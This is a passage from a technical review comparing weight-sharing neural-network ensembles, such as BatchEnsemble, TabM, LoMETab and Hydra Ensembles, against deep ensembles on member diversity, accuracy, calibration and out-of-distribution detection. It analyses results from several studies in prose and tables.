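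With 100 sets of vectors, one frozen set of shared weights was used to classify 100 different groups of objects. Some of the difference came from the new final layers, which can map the same features to different answers. The lead over batch-normalisation tuning suggests that the vectors contributed too. The tasks were also related, because they all came from one collection of photographs. Wen and colleagues warn that rank-1 changes may be too weak when tasks vary a lot, and that the shared weights W learn only from the first task.

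### Why members might stay together anyway

In the lifelong-learning experiment, each member had its own data, so it could not succeed by copying another member. In an ordinary BatchEnsemble, every member learns the same labels, and averaging the members' losses does not reward disagreement. Deep ensembles have no such reward either, but their members still become different because, as Summers and Dinneen found, training amplifies any small difference between separate networks.

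A plausible explanation is that weight sharing blocks this amplification. Random influences on training still change W unpredictably, but every member shares those changes, so members can differ only in their vectors. Like Gillis and Trappenberg's explanation based on gradients, this one is inferred from how the method works. Testing it properly would mean tracking the members through training.

Havasi and colleagues' results with MIMO networks suggest the same. With the amount of sharing unchanged, the members were nearly identical when they all trained on the same image and almost separate when they trained on independent images.

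Wen and colleagues also measured diversity directly, as disagreement divided by the error rate, which Fort and colleagues had used in their plots. They trained ensembles of four ResNet-32 networks, with four times the usual number of filters, on all of CIFAR-10 and on random subsets of it. With all the data, BatchEnsemble members were more diverse than MC dropout members but less diverse than separate networks. Wen and colleagues attributed the gap from separate networks to the limited expressiveness of rank-1 perturbations. With half the data or less, BatchEnsemble was about as diverse and as accurate as a deep ensemble. The last column gives BatchEnsemble's gain over a single network as a share of the deep ensemble's gain.

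| CIFAR-10 training data used | Single network (%) | MC dropout (%) | BatchEnsemble (%) | Deep ensemble (%) | Share of the gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.22 | 95.40 | 95.61 | 96.09 | 45 |
| Half | 92.20 | 92.43 | 92.93 | 93.01 | 90 |
| A fifth | 82.32 | 84.50 | 86.08 | 86.17 | 98 |
| A tenth | 69.37 | 71.30 | 76.75 | 76.77 | over 99 |

The perturbations had rank one in every row, so rank alone cannot explain why the gap appears only in the first. Wen and colleagues suggest that with little data the weights stay close to their starting values, so the members stay as diverse as they began. If so, the members lose diversity because training moves them away from those values, as the MNIST similarities also imply. Rank may still matter in combination with the data, since fitting more images accurately may require finer adjustments than two vectors per layer allow.

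They predict from this result that BatchEnsemble will gain most in networks that are large relative to their data. Zamyatin and colleagues likewise attribute most of the conflict between the two studies' results to scale, because Wen and colleagues used wider, deeper networks and trained them for up to 375 passes over the data instead of 75. But Wen and colleagues also gave each member different images in every batch and initialized the vectors differently, and both choices affect diversity.

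### Random signs against values near 1

Zamyatin and colleagues say that their initialisation, a normal distribution around 1, follows the original implementation, although Wen and colleagues describe random signs in their appendix. *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (2020), by Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues, lists four schemes from the earlier BatchEnsemble work, of which two are normal distributions around 1 and two are random signs with a probability of +1 of either 0.5 or 0.75. Wenzel and colleagues tuned the choice separately for each ensemble size, dataset and network, and found that performance was sensitive to it. The MNIST experiment therefore tested a recognised version of BatchEnsemble, but not the one whose diversity Wen and colleagues measured.

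Starting a member's scales near 1 affects a ReLU unit differently from starting them with random signs. The unit passes on a positive signal and turns a negative one into zero. If biases are ignored, multiplying the signal by a positive number changes the unit's strength but not which inputs switch it on, while multiplying by a negative number makes it switch on for exactly the inputs that used to leave it off. The next layer can even undo a positive scale, since an output scale of 2 followed by an input scale of 0.5 cancels exactly. With a standard deviation of 0.5 around 1, only 2.3 per cent of the scales are negative, and two members give opposite signs to about 4 per cent of units, compared with half of units when the signs are random. Members that start with random signs therefore detect different features, whereas members that start near 1 mostly detect the same features at different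 strengths. This reasoning concerns the start of training and does not establish that the difference survives to the end.

To test that, Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained a four-member BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10 with each start, using a Wide ResNet-16-4 and ten random seeds. Training stopped once the NLL on held-out images had not improved for ten passes. In the *shared* version, all members held out the same 2 per cent of the training images. In the *disjoint* version, each member held out a different set, so the other members trained on the images used to test it.

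| Start of the vectors | Held-out images | Passes before stopping | Error (%) | NLL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1, deviation 0.1 | Shared | 12 | 11.0 | 0.440 | 0.007 |
| Around 1, deviation 0.5 | Shared | 14 | 10.2 | 0.363 | 0.026 |
| Random signs | Shared | 40 | 7.9 | 0.258 | 0.106 |
| Around 1, deviation 0.1 | Disjoint | 52 | 8.0 | 0.446 | 0.011 |
| Around 1, deviation 0.5 | Disjoint | 59 | 7.8 | 0.432 | 0.017 |
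| Random signs | Disjoint | 27 | 8.6 | 0.269 | 0.104 |
| Deep ensemble | Shared | 45 | 6.7 | 0.221 | 0.086 |

On shared held-out images, random-sign initialization gave four times the JSD of the initialization that Zamyatin and colleagues used, and 15 times that of the narrower one. All the perturbations were rank-1, so rank-1 structure does not force members to be near-identical, at least in this setting.

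The error rates in the shared rows exaggerate the benefit of random signs, because the networks that started near 1 stopped after 12 to 14 passes, while the others trained for about 40. In the disjoint rows, the networks that started near 1 trained for more than 50 passes, and their error was equal to or lower than that of random signs. However, their JSD was still only a tenth to a sixth of the random-sign value, and their NLL was much worse.

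The disjoint version also shows how much the members had in common. When the vectors started near 1, each member did almost as well on its own held-out images as on its training images, and clearly worse on the test images. Fredsgaard and Schmidt take this as evidence that information about the held-out images leaked through W from the other members, which had trained on them. Members that started with random signs had an ordinary gap between training and held-out images, which suggests that they inherited little of what the others had learned about particular images.

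With random signs, BatchEnsemble was more diverse than the deep ensemble (JSD of 0.106 against 0.086), but its error was 1.2 points higher. Some of the disagreement probably came from weaker members, the same trade-off between diversity and member accuracy that Krogh and Vedelsby described.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt also ran this test in an unusual setting, without weight decay. With tuned weight decay and a longer schedule, their deep ensembles of the same network reached an error of about 4.1 per cent, and nobody knows whether the advantage of random signs holds there. They note that developers of some very large vision models used starts around 1, and report finding no direct comparison with random signs at that scale.

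Blørstad and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble members can agree on familiar inputs and still differ on unfamiliar ones, though less than separately trained networks do. On ordinary test data from a housing dataset, the variance between members' predictions was 0.001 for both BatchEnsemble and a deep ensemble. Outside the range of the training data, it rose to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble, about a fifth of the deep ensemble's 0.386.

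### Raising the rank

If rank one were the main obstacle, a higher rank should remove it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoMETab*, tried this on tabular data, starting from TabM, the tabular version of BatchEnsemble. Write q for the rank and **1** for a matrix of ones. Member i uses

W_i = W ∘ (**1** + A_i B_i^T)

where A_i is an m by q matrix and B_i an n by q matrix, both private to the member. If A_i B_i^T is close to zero, the member stays close to W. Each member adds q(m + n) parameters per layer. In the 512 by 512 layer, four members of rank 16 need 327,680 parameters in all, 31 per cent of what four separate layers need. Their reachable weights are still a measure-zero set.

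Choi and colleagues prove that LoMETab includes every BatchEnsemble once q is at least 2. To reproduce a BatchEnsemble member, A_i B_i^T must equal s_i r_i^T − **1**, which has rank at most two because it is the difference of two rank-1 matrices. Any matrix of rank two or less splits into factors A_i and B_i with two columns each. In the running example, s_1 r_1^T − **1** = [2 −2; 1 −1] − [1 1; 1 1] = [1 −3; 0 −2], which has rank two.

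BatchEnsemble cannot produce every pair of members. Suppose one member keeps W and the other doubles the two diagonal entries of a 2 by 2 block. The entrywise ratios in that block are [2 1; 1 2], which has determinant 3 and therefore rank 2, so no BatchEnsemble can produce the pair. The rank-1 version of LoMETab differs from BatchEnsemble because adding **1** can raise the rank of the whole multiplier to two.

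Choi and colleagues then compared LoMETab with an additive version, W_i = W + A_i B_i^T, which has the same number of private parameters. They trained both on three classification datasets for 200 passes, using the same network, optimiser, number of members and rank. They measured diversity by *pairwise KL*, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between two members' class probabilities, which is zero when the members agree exactly. The additive members quickly fell to low diversity and stayed there, while LoMETab's members remained much more diverse throughout. Two ensembles with the same number of private parameters can therefore differ widely in diversity, which is another reason not to infer diversity from a count of dimensions.

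The comparison is less conclusive about additive perturbations in general. An additive change of a given size affects a small weight differently from a large one. The same settings may not suit both versions, so a separately tuned additive ensemble might have done better.

### What rank and starting scale each do

LoMETab draws the entries of A_i and B_i from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the *starting scale*. Choi and colleagues trained ensembles of 32 members at five ranks from 1 to 16 and six scales from 0.1 to 3, and averaged each result over 15 seeds. On higgs-small, a two-class dataset of simulated particle collisions, pairwise KL stayed between 0.0001 and 0.0002 at every rank when the scale was 0.1. At a scale of 1, it rose from 0.006 at rank 1 to 0.063 at rank 16.

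The apparently strong effect of rank is confounded with size, because a higher rank also makes the perturbation larger. Each entry of A_i B_i^T is a sum of q products, each with a standard deviation of σ², so the entry has a standard deviation of σ²√q. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 therefore multiplies the size by four, as doubling σ does. The table compares some of the results by perturbation size.

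| Rank | Scale | Size of the perturbation, σ²√q | Pairwise KL | Disagreement (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.8 | 72.0 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.04 | under 0.001 | 1.0 | 72.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.006 | 5.3 | 72.2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.009 | 6.7 | 72.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.035 | 13.0 | 72.8 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 0.063 | 15.4 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.042 | 14.1 | 72.8 |
| 16 | 3 | 36 | 0.069 | 16.1 | 72.6 |

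At equal ensemble size, rank-1 and rank-16 perturbations produce similar disagreement between members and even more similar accuracy, so most of the apparent effect of rank comes from ensemble size. Higher rank does add some diversity at the same size. With ensembles of size 4, pairwise KL is 0.063 for rank 16 and 0.035 for rank 1.

Larger perturbations probably make members differ more because, like random signs, they reverse the signs of weights. A rank-1 perturbation multiplies each weight by 1 plus the product of two random numbers, which reverses the weight's sign when the product is below −1. The calculated share of weights reversed is almost zero at a scale of 0.1, 10 per cent at a scale of 1 and 30 per cent at a scale of 2. At the same scales, the members' disagreement rises from 0.8 to 5.3 to 13.0 per cent.

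Pairwise KL varied by a factor of several hundred over the whole grid, but accuracy varied only between 71.9 and 73.0 per cent. The standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was 0.1 to 0.3 points. With rank 1 alone, increasing the scale raised accuracy from 72.0 to 72.8 per cent, most of the available gain. With the largest perturbations, at rank 16 and a scale of 3, the members were as diverse as in the best settings, but accuracy fell back to 72.6 per cent. On adult, a census dataset for predicting income, accuracy stayed between 86.4 and 86.9 per cent over the whole grid.

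For regression, the Krogh-Vedelsby identity separates the quality of the members from their diversity. The table applies it to the California housing data. Choi and colleagues report the spread and the ensemble's root-mean-square error (RMSE), and the last column follows from those two.

| Rank | Scale | Spread of the members | Ensemble RMSE | Implied member RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.472 | 0.473 |
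| 1 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.455 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.044 | 0.443 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.041 | 0.438 | 0.483 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.033 | 0.441 | 0.477 |

As the scale at rank 1 rose from 0.1 to 3, the typical member got worse but the ensemble got better, because the spread grew by more than the members' squared error. Diversity clearly helped here, unlike in the large image classifiers of Abe and colleagues. The largest improvement was 0.034, and rank 1 achieved 0.029 of it. The higher ranks in the table gave slightly better members and less spread. More spread did not always reduce the ensemble's error, however. On a dataset of Black Friday purchases, rank 16 at a scale of 3 had both the largest spread and the worst error in the grid.

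In their main benchmark, Choi and colleagues let an automatic search choose the rank and scale for each of 77 prediction tasks. It chose a rank above 1 in 68 of them, which seems to favour higher ranks, but some of those ranks may have been a way to make the perturbations larger than the scale limit allowed. The search could not set the scale above 1.0, and it chose 1.0 in 46 tasks. In a separate comparison on nine datasets, they fixed the scale at 1.0 and took the best of the five ranks for an ensemble of 16 members. This ensemble beat a 32-member TabM on five datasets and lost on four. Its largest gain, 2.6 per cent on a forest-cover dataset, came at rank 1.

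## Results on image classification

In 2020, Wen and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble recovered much of a deep ensemble's gain over a single network on CIFAR-10. In 2026, Zamyatin and colleagues found it no more accurate than a single network on the same dataset and only slightly better calibrated. Both teams used four members and standard ResNet classifiers, so the results probably differ because of how the teams sized, trained or initialized the networks.

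### The 2020 results

Wen and colleagues used a ResNet-32 with four times the usual number of filters, so that it could fit every training image in CIFAR-100. They trained BatchEnsemble and MC dropout for 375 epochs and the single network for 250.

| ResNet-32, four times the filters | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.31 | 0.033 | 78.32 | 0.093 |
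| MC dropout | 95.72 | 0.029 | 78.89 | 0.090 |
| BatchEnsemble | 95.94 | 0.024 | 80.32 | 0.089 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.30 | 0.023 | 81.02 | 0.068 |

On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble was 0.99 percentage points more accurate than the single network. BatchEnsemble gained 0.63 points, or 64 per cent of the deep ensemble's gain. On CIFAR-100, it achieved 74 per cent of the deep ensemble's gain. MC dropout achieved 41 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 21 per cent on CIFAR-100. Wen and colleagues attribute the larger gain on CIFAR-100 to its smaller number of training images per class (500, against 5,000 for CIFAR-10), which fits their finding that BatchEnsemble does best when data are scarce.

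These shares are rough because a lead of 0.63 points is 63 images out of 10,000, and the accuracies have no error bars. When the same team repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison for their small-data experiment, BatchEnsemble recovered only 45 per cent of the gain. In Dusenberry and colleagues' results for a Wide ResNet-28-10, the share was 33 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 59 per cent on CIFAR-100. Some of the gain may also come from longer training, since the single network was trained for 125 fewer passes through the data.

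BatchEnsemble recovered nearly all of the deep ensemble's improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 but only 16 per cent of it on CIFAR-100, where BatchEnsemble had gained the most accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images. BatchEnsemble and MC dropout were about equally accurate at every strength of corruption, but BatchEnsemble was better calibrated on average as the corruption grew stronger. MC dropout used eight passes, and increasing this to 128 made no significant difference. Adding dropout to each BatchEnsemble member improved accuracy and calibration, and the combined method came close to the deep ensemble.

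### The 2026 results

Zamyatin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 75 epochs and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. MC dropout used four forward passes and a dropout rate of 0.1.

They used dropout only for predictions, although Gal and Ghahramani also use it in training. This version was slightly less accurate than the single network on clean images, possibly because a network trained without dropout has not learned to make accurate predictions with units missing.

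| Test images | Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 94.1 | 0.237 | 0.034 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 93.6 | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-10 | BatchEnsemble | 93.8 | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 95.2 | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.037 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Single network | 55.8 | 2.545 | 0.323 | – |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 57.8 | 2.054 | 0.251 | 0.088 |
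| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BatchEnsemble | 54.7 | 2.357 | 0.308 | 0.008 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 57.5 | 1.682 | 0.206 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble was less accurate than the single network by 0.3 points on clean images and 1.1 points on images with the strongest corruption. Both differences are within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, so the safest reading is that the two were equally accurate. The JSD between BatchEnsemble members was about a twentieth of the deep ensemble's on both sets of images. Zamyatin and colleagues went on to examine this low diversity in their MNIST test.

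MC dropout's slight lead in accuracy over the deep ensemble on corrupted images is also within the intervals.

The table below shows what share of the deep ensemble's improvement over a single network each less resource-intensive method achieved. "None" means the method did worse than the single network.

| Study | Test images | Score | MC dropout (%) | BatchEnsemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 41 | 64 |
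| Wen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ECE | 40 | 95 |
| Wen and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 21 | 74 |
| Wen and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ECE | 12 | 16 |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | None | None |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | NLL | 32 | 8 |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ECE | 48 | 7 |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 118 | None |
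| Zamyatin and colleagues | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | NLL | 57 | 22 |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ECE | 62 | 13 |

The two low-compute methods rank in opposite orders in the two studies. BatchEnsemble beat MC dropout on every score Wen and colleagues reported, while MC dropout recovered more of the improvement in probabilities in the study by Zamyatin and colleagues. The placement of dropout may explain part of this difference. Wen and colleagues describe adding one layer with dropout just before the output, so all the passes would share the same image features. Zamyatin and colleagues put dropout inside every residual block, so the features could differ between passes.

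### House numbers and the kernel-wise variant

Zamyatin and colleagues also tried to detect house-number images from SVHN by the low confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks' predictions. They scored each image by the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, so disagreement between members affected the score only by changing that average. The table includes their kernel-wise version of BatchEnsemble, which rescales the entries within each filter instead of whole channels.

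| Method | AUPR | AUROC | FPR95 | JSD on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.938 | 0.893 | 0.318 | – |
| MC dropout | 0.932 | 0.884 | 0.324 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.932 | 0.888 | 0.297 | 0.010 |
| BatchEnsemble, kernel-wise | 0.944 | 0.911 | 0.231 | 0.043 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.199 | 0.277 |

The deep ensemble wrongly classified 20 per cent of the house-number images as familiar, compared with 32 per cent for the single network. Ordinary BatchEnsemble and MC dropout did about as well as the single network.

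The kernel-wise version was the best of the less resource-intensive methods at detection, although it had been the least accurate on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-10. It recovered 58 per cent of the deep ensemble's improvement in AUROC and 73 per cent of that in FPR95. Zamyatin and colleagues conclude that it falls short of MC dropout in diversity and performance. That is true of its JSD and accuracy, but it beat MC dropout on all three detection scores. Its advantage over a single network is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. If the advantage is real, it probably comes from the lower confidence of the individual members.

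### What could explain the conflict

Zamyatin and colleagues' explanation from scale is only partly right about the networks, because the 2020 network was deeper than the 2026 one but not wider. The 2020 network, a ResNet-32 with four times the usual filters, had 64, 128 and 256 filters in its three stages and about 7.4 million parameters. The 2026 network, a standard ResNet-18, had 64 to 512 filters and 11.17 million parameters. Wen and colleagues expected BatchEnsemble to gain most in networks that are large relative to their data, so the ResNet-18 should have gained more. Zamyatin and colleagues add that the single network of 2020 was already better than those in earlier benchmarks, which suggests to them that capacity produced much of the reported gain. But Wen and colleagues measured the gain against a single network of the same width, so width alone cannot explain it.

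Training length is harder to rule out. The shared weights were trained for 375 passes in 2020, five times as many as in 2026, although each member saw only about 94 passes' worth of images, against 75 in 2026. Hofman and colleagues provide a partial test. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, nearly three times as many as in 2026, with ten BatchEnsemble members and the same starting distribution that Zamyatin and colleagues used. With CIFAR-100 images as the unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC was 0.875 for BatchEnsemble, 0.872 for a single network and 0.901 for a deep ensemble. The longer training therefore did not make this version a good substitute for a deep ensemble.

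The batches also differed, because only Wen and colleagues gave each member different images at every step. Over a whole run, however, every member in the 2020 study saw the full training set many times, so only the order differed. Gorishniy and colleagues found that sharing batches hurt performance only slightly on tabular data. Independent images were essential to MIMO, but unlike BatchEnsemble's members, MIMO's members receive different images through the same input layer. A direct test on images would have to change only the batches.

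Of the four factors, the starting values are the best-supported explanation, at least for diversity. In Fredsgaard and Schmidt's test, members that started from random signs, as in Wen and colleagues' study, were far more diverse than members that started near 1, as in Zamyatin and colleagues' study, but not reliably more accurate. The starting values can therefore explain much of the gap in diversity between the two studies, but probably not the whole gap in accuracy. No study in this report varies all four factors separately on images. Zamyatin and colleagues suggest repeating their measurements in the exact settings of the 2020 paper.

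They also write that Wen and colleagues did not analyse functional diversity, but the 2020 paper has a section on disagreement between members. It also plots the entropy of predictions on CIFAR-100 images for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble both made less confident predictions than a single network. The criticism is correct for JSD and the similarity of the members' weights, which the paper leaves out. Both teams measured diversity, but they ranked BatchEnsemble and MC dropout in opposite orders.

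### ImageNet

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran an early benchmark of many methods under one protocol, and Zamyatin and colleagues took this benchmark as their model. According to Wen and colleagues, it found that deep ensembles had the best accuracy and ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10, well ahead of dropout, temperature scaling and variational Bayesian networks. Software libraries later made such comparisons easier. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes a PyTorch library that includes BatchEnsemble, Masksembles, MIMO and Packed-Ensembles, and compares it with Uncertainty Baselines, an earlier TensorFlow collection. Zamyatin and colleagues took most of their default settings from Torch-Uncertainty.

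Hofman and colleagues ran 23 methods on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and three random seeds. In their *selective prediction* test, they gradually excluded more of the inputs on which the model was least certain, measured accuracy on the rest, and reported the area under the resulting curve. The area is larger when the model is accurate and its errors are concentrated among its least certain predictions. They also tested how well each method detects unfamiliar images. The near set contains objects that resemble ImageNet's classes but belong to none of them, and the far set contains textures and photographs of plants and animals.

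| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Selective prediction | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| MC dropout, 100 passes | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| BatchEnsemble, 10 members | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| Ensemble of 10 full networks | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

BatchEnsemble did worse than the single network on all three tests, and MC dropout never beat the single network by more than 0.001. Temperature scaling beat both methods at detecting unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, the selective-prediction scores were 0.997 for the deep ensemble, 0.993 for both the single network and BatchEnsemble, and 0.990 for MC dropout.

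In the ImageNet test, all ten full networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of 20 further passes of training, so they are not a deep ensemble in the strict sense. BatchEnsemble's ten members also started from those weights, which makes the comparison fairer than one against networks trained separately from the beginning. Still, only the ten separate copies became useful as an ensemble. The BatchEnsemble members' vectors started very close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the test does not measure how random signs would perform.

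BatchEnsemble did a little better when Dusenberry and colleagues tested it with ResNet-50s. Its gain in accuracy was a little under a third of the deep ensemble's, if the single ResNet-50 that Havasi and colleagues trained is a fair baseline.

### How much the score and the amount of data matter

The results of Hofman and colleagues also show how much the detection of unfamiliar images depends on the score. They normally use JSD for this. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a very small JSD can work if it is larger for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. With JSD, BatchEnsemble reached an AUROC of 0.926 on SVHN, close to the deep ensemble's 0.948.

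Hofman and colleagues then tried a score that is zero whenever all members predict the same class. On CIFAR-100 images, AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.730 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.901 to 0.799 for the deep ensemble. They found the largest drops in methods whose members rarely disagree, including BatchEnsemble. BatchEnsemble's members may differ usefully in their probabilities while nearly always choosing the same class, so a test based only on disagreement may understate what they can do.

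Another of their tests is relevant to Wen and colleagues' claim that BatchEnsemble does best with little data. In *active learning*, a model starts with a few labelled examples and selects others for people to label. A ResNet-18 started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and selected 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. The score is the average test accuracy over the process. A single network scored 0.794 when it selected images at random and 0.815 when it selected those whose two most likely classes were closest in probability. BatchEnsemble scored 0.821 and the deep ensemble 0.843, both selecting images by JSD.

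BatchEnsemble achieved about a fifth of the deep ensemble's gain over the better single network, although it never trained on more than 10,000 images. Wen and colleagues had found that it achieved almost the whole gain when trained on 5,000 or 10,000. The tests differ because each method here chose its own training images, but the result suggests that training on little data does not help every version of BatchEnsemble equally.

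### Subnetwork methods on CIFAR

Laurent and colleagues reported a much better NLL on CIFAR-100 for Packed-Ensembles than for a deep ensemble of Wide ResNet-28-10 networks (0.678 against 0.903). *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) adopts their protocol but lists an NLL of 0.602, an ECE of 0.033 and 83.0 per cent accuracy for the same kind of deep ensemble. Compared with this result, Packed-Ensembles have a worse NLL but are still 0.9 points more accurate.

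The training recipe is a likely reason for the difference, since image mixing lowers confidence and averaging several networks lowers it further. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) studied this interaction in BatchEnsemble, MC dropout and deep ensembles.

Packed-Ensembles kept a small advantage over the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 with the Wide ResNet, with 96.2 per cent accuracy against 95.8 and an NLL of 0.133 against 0.143. MIMO reached 94.7 per cent accuracy in the same test.

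### Vision transformers

*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) compares most of these methods on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using ensembles of three members each. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a set of 13 million images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet or CIFAR-100. The AUROC columns show averages over several sets of unfamiliar images.

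| ViT-B/16, three members | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet NLL | ImageNet AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.67 | 0.71 | 0.844 | 92.15 | 0.25 | 0.855 |
| MC dropout | 80.30 | 0.73 | 0.837 | 92.04 | 0.25 | 0.847 |
| BatchEnsemble | 80.53 | 0.72 | 0.843 | 92.19 | 0.26 | 0.863 |
| MIMO | 80.59 | 0.72 | 0.836 | 92.62 | 0.23 | 0.881 |
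| Packed-Ensembles | 79.23 | 0.78 | 0.833 | 90.63 | 0.31 | 0.870 |
| Hydra Ensembles | 80.88 | 0.74 | 0.863 | 92.11 | 0.28 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.19 | 0.65 | 0.855 | 93.52 | 0.22 | 0.861 |

BatchEnsemble was again about as accurate as a single network, scoring 0.14 points lower on ImageNet and 0.04 points higher on CIFAR-100, where the deep ensemble gained 1.37 points. Packed-Ensembles, which had done well in large ResNets on CIFAR, was more than a point less accurate than a single network on both datasets. MIMO achieved about a third of the deep ensemble's accuracy gain on CIFAR-100 but none of it on ImageNet.

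The comparison puts BatchEnsemble at a disadvantage. Gabetni and colleagues added its vectors to a single pretrained network, because pretraining takes a lot of compute, but they pretrained each member of the deep ensemble separately from a different random start. BatchEnsemble's members could therefore diverge only during the short fine-tuning stage.

Hydra Ensembles are Gabetni and colleagues' own method, and it too starts from one pretrained network. A transformer layer contains several *attention heads*, which decide how much each part of the image draws on every other part, followed by a fully connected block. The method has four steps:

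1. Make three copies of the pretrained network and remove different attention heads from each. On ImageNet, each copy keeps an average of eight of the 12 heads per layer.
2. Fine-tune each copy separately.
3. Average the three copies' fully connected blocks into one shared set of weights.
4. Keep each copy's attention heads separate, and run all three members together.

These members shared their fully connected weights but were still diverse. They disagreed on 11 per cent of ImageNet images, against 13 per cent for the deep ensemble, and on 48 per cent of unfamiliar images, against 58 per cent. When the copies had the same heads removed and differed only in the order of their training data, disagreement on ImageNet fell to 2 per cent. The earlier finding that tiny random differences make separate networks diverge came from networks trained from scratch, and fine-tuning a finished network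 seems to allow much less divergence.

Despite their diversity, Hydra Ensembles gained only 0.21 points of accuracy over the single network on ImageNet, compared with 1.52 for the deep ensemble, and their NLL was worse than the single network's. One reason is that removing heads weakens each member. A single network pruned in a similar way reached 80.22 per cent, so averaging added about 0.7 points to members that started 0.45 points behind the unpruned network. Hydra Ensembles detected unfamiliar images better than the deep ensemble on both datasets, but one pruned network alone had an AUROC of 0.857 on ImageNet and 0.898 on CIFAR-100. Much of that advantage came from the choice of heads rather than from averaging.

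## Results on tabular and time-series data

On tabular data, such as a table of houses with their size, age and price, ensembles whose members share most of their weights have often matched or beaten ensembles whose members have separate weights. In most of the image results, the weight-sharing ensembles did worse. The tabular networks are usually multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers and much smaller than image classifiers.

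### From separate networks to TabM

Gorishniy and colleagues developed TabM by changing an ordinary deep ensemble one piece at a time. Each version had 32 members, and they tested it on 46 public datasets (28 for regression and 18 for classification) with training sets of 1,800 to 723,000 rows. For each dataset, they tuned hyperparameters such as width, depth and learning rate on a validation set, retrained the tuned version from several random seeds (usually 15), and compared its average test score with that of a single tuned MLP.

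| Version | What changes | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Tune one MLP, then train 32 copies separately from different seeds | Baseline |
| TabM-packed | Train 32 unshared MLPs side by side, and tune and stop them as one ensemble | Clearly better |
| TabM-naive | Replace the 32 sets of weights with BatchEnsemble's shared weights | Better still |
| TabM-mini | Keep only the input vector of the first layer | Slightly better than TabM-naive |
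| TabM | Restore all the vectors, but start every scaling vector except the first at 1 | Best |

TabM-packed uses the Packed-Ensembles layout with full-sized members, so its networks are the same as those in the independently trained deep ensemble and share no weights. Its lead over that baseline comes from when training stops and how the hyperparameters are chosen. Each baseline network stops training when its own validation score stops improving, and uses the hyperparameters that work best for a single network. Both choices handicap the deep ensemble, because what is best for one network may not be best for their averaged prediction.

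The Krogh-Vedelsby identity shows how stopping each network at its own best point can give a worse ensemble. Suppose that after 20 passes through the data the members have an average squared error of 10 and a spread of 2, so the ensemble's error is 10 − 2 = 8. After 30 passes the members have begun to overfit and their average error has risen to 11, but their spread has grown to 5, so the ensemble's error has fallen to 11 − 5 = 6. The experiment changed stopping and tuning together, so it does not show how much each contributed to the gain.

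Comparing TabM-naive with TabM-packed is a fair test of weight sharing. Both train all members together and stop when the ensemble performs best, but only TabM-naive shares weights, and it did better, although its members can represent far fewer functions.

In a network with N hidden layers, each BatchEnsemble member has 3N vectors of its own, with an input vector, an output vector and a bias for every layer. Gorishniy and colleagues found that removing only the first input vector made the results worse, while keeping only that vector, as TabM-mini does, gave slightly better results than keeping all 3N. The first input vector rescales the features before the shared weights mix them. If its entries are random signs, one member might receive a house's size and age while another receives its size and minus its age, so the same weights compute different things for each. TabM-mini's members share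 everything except this vector and their output layers.

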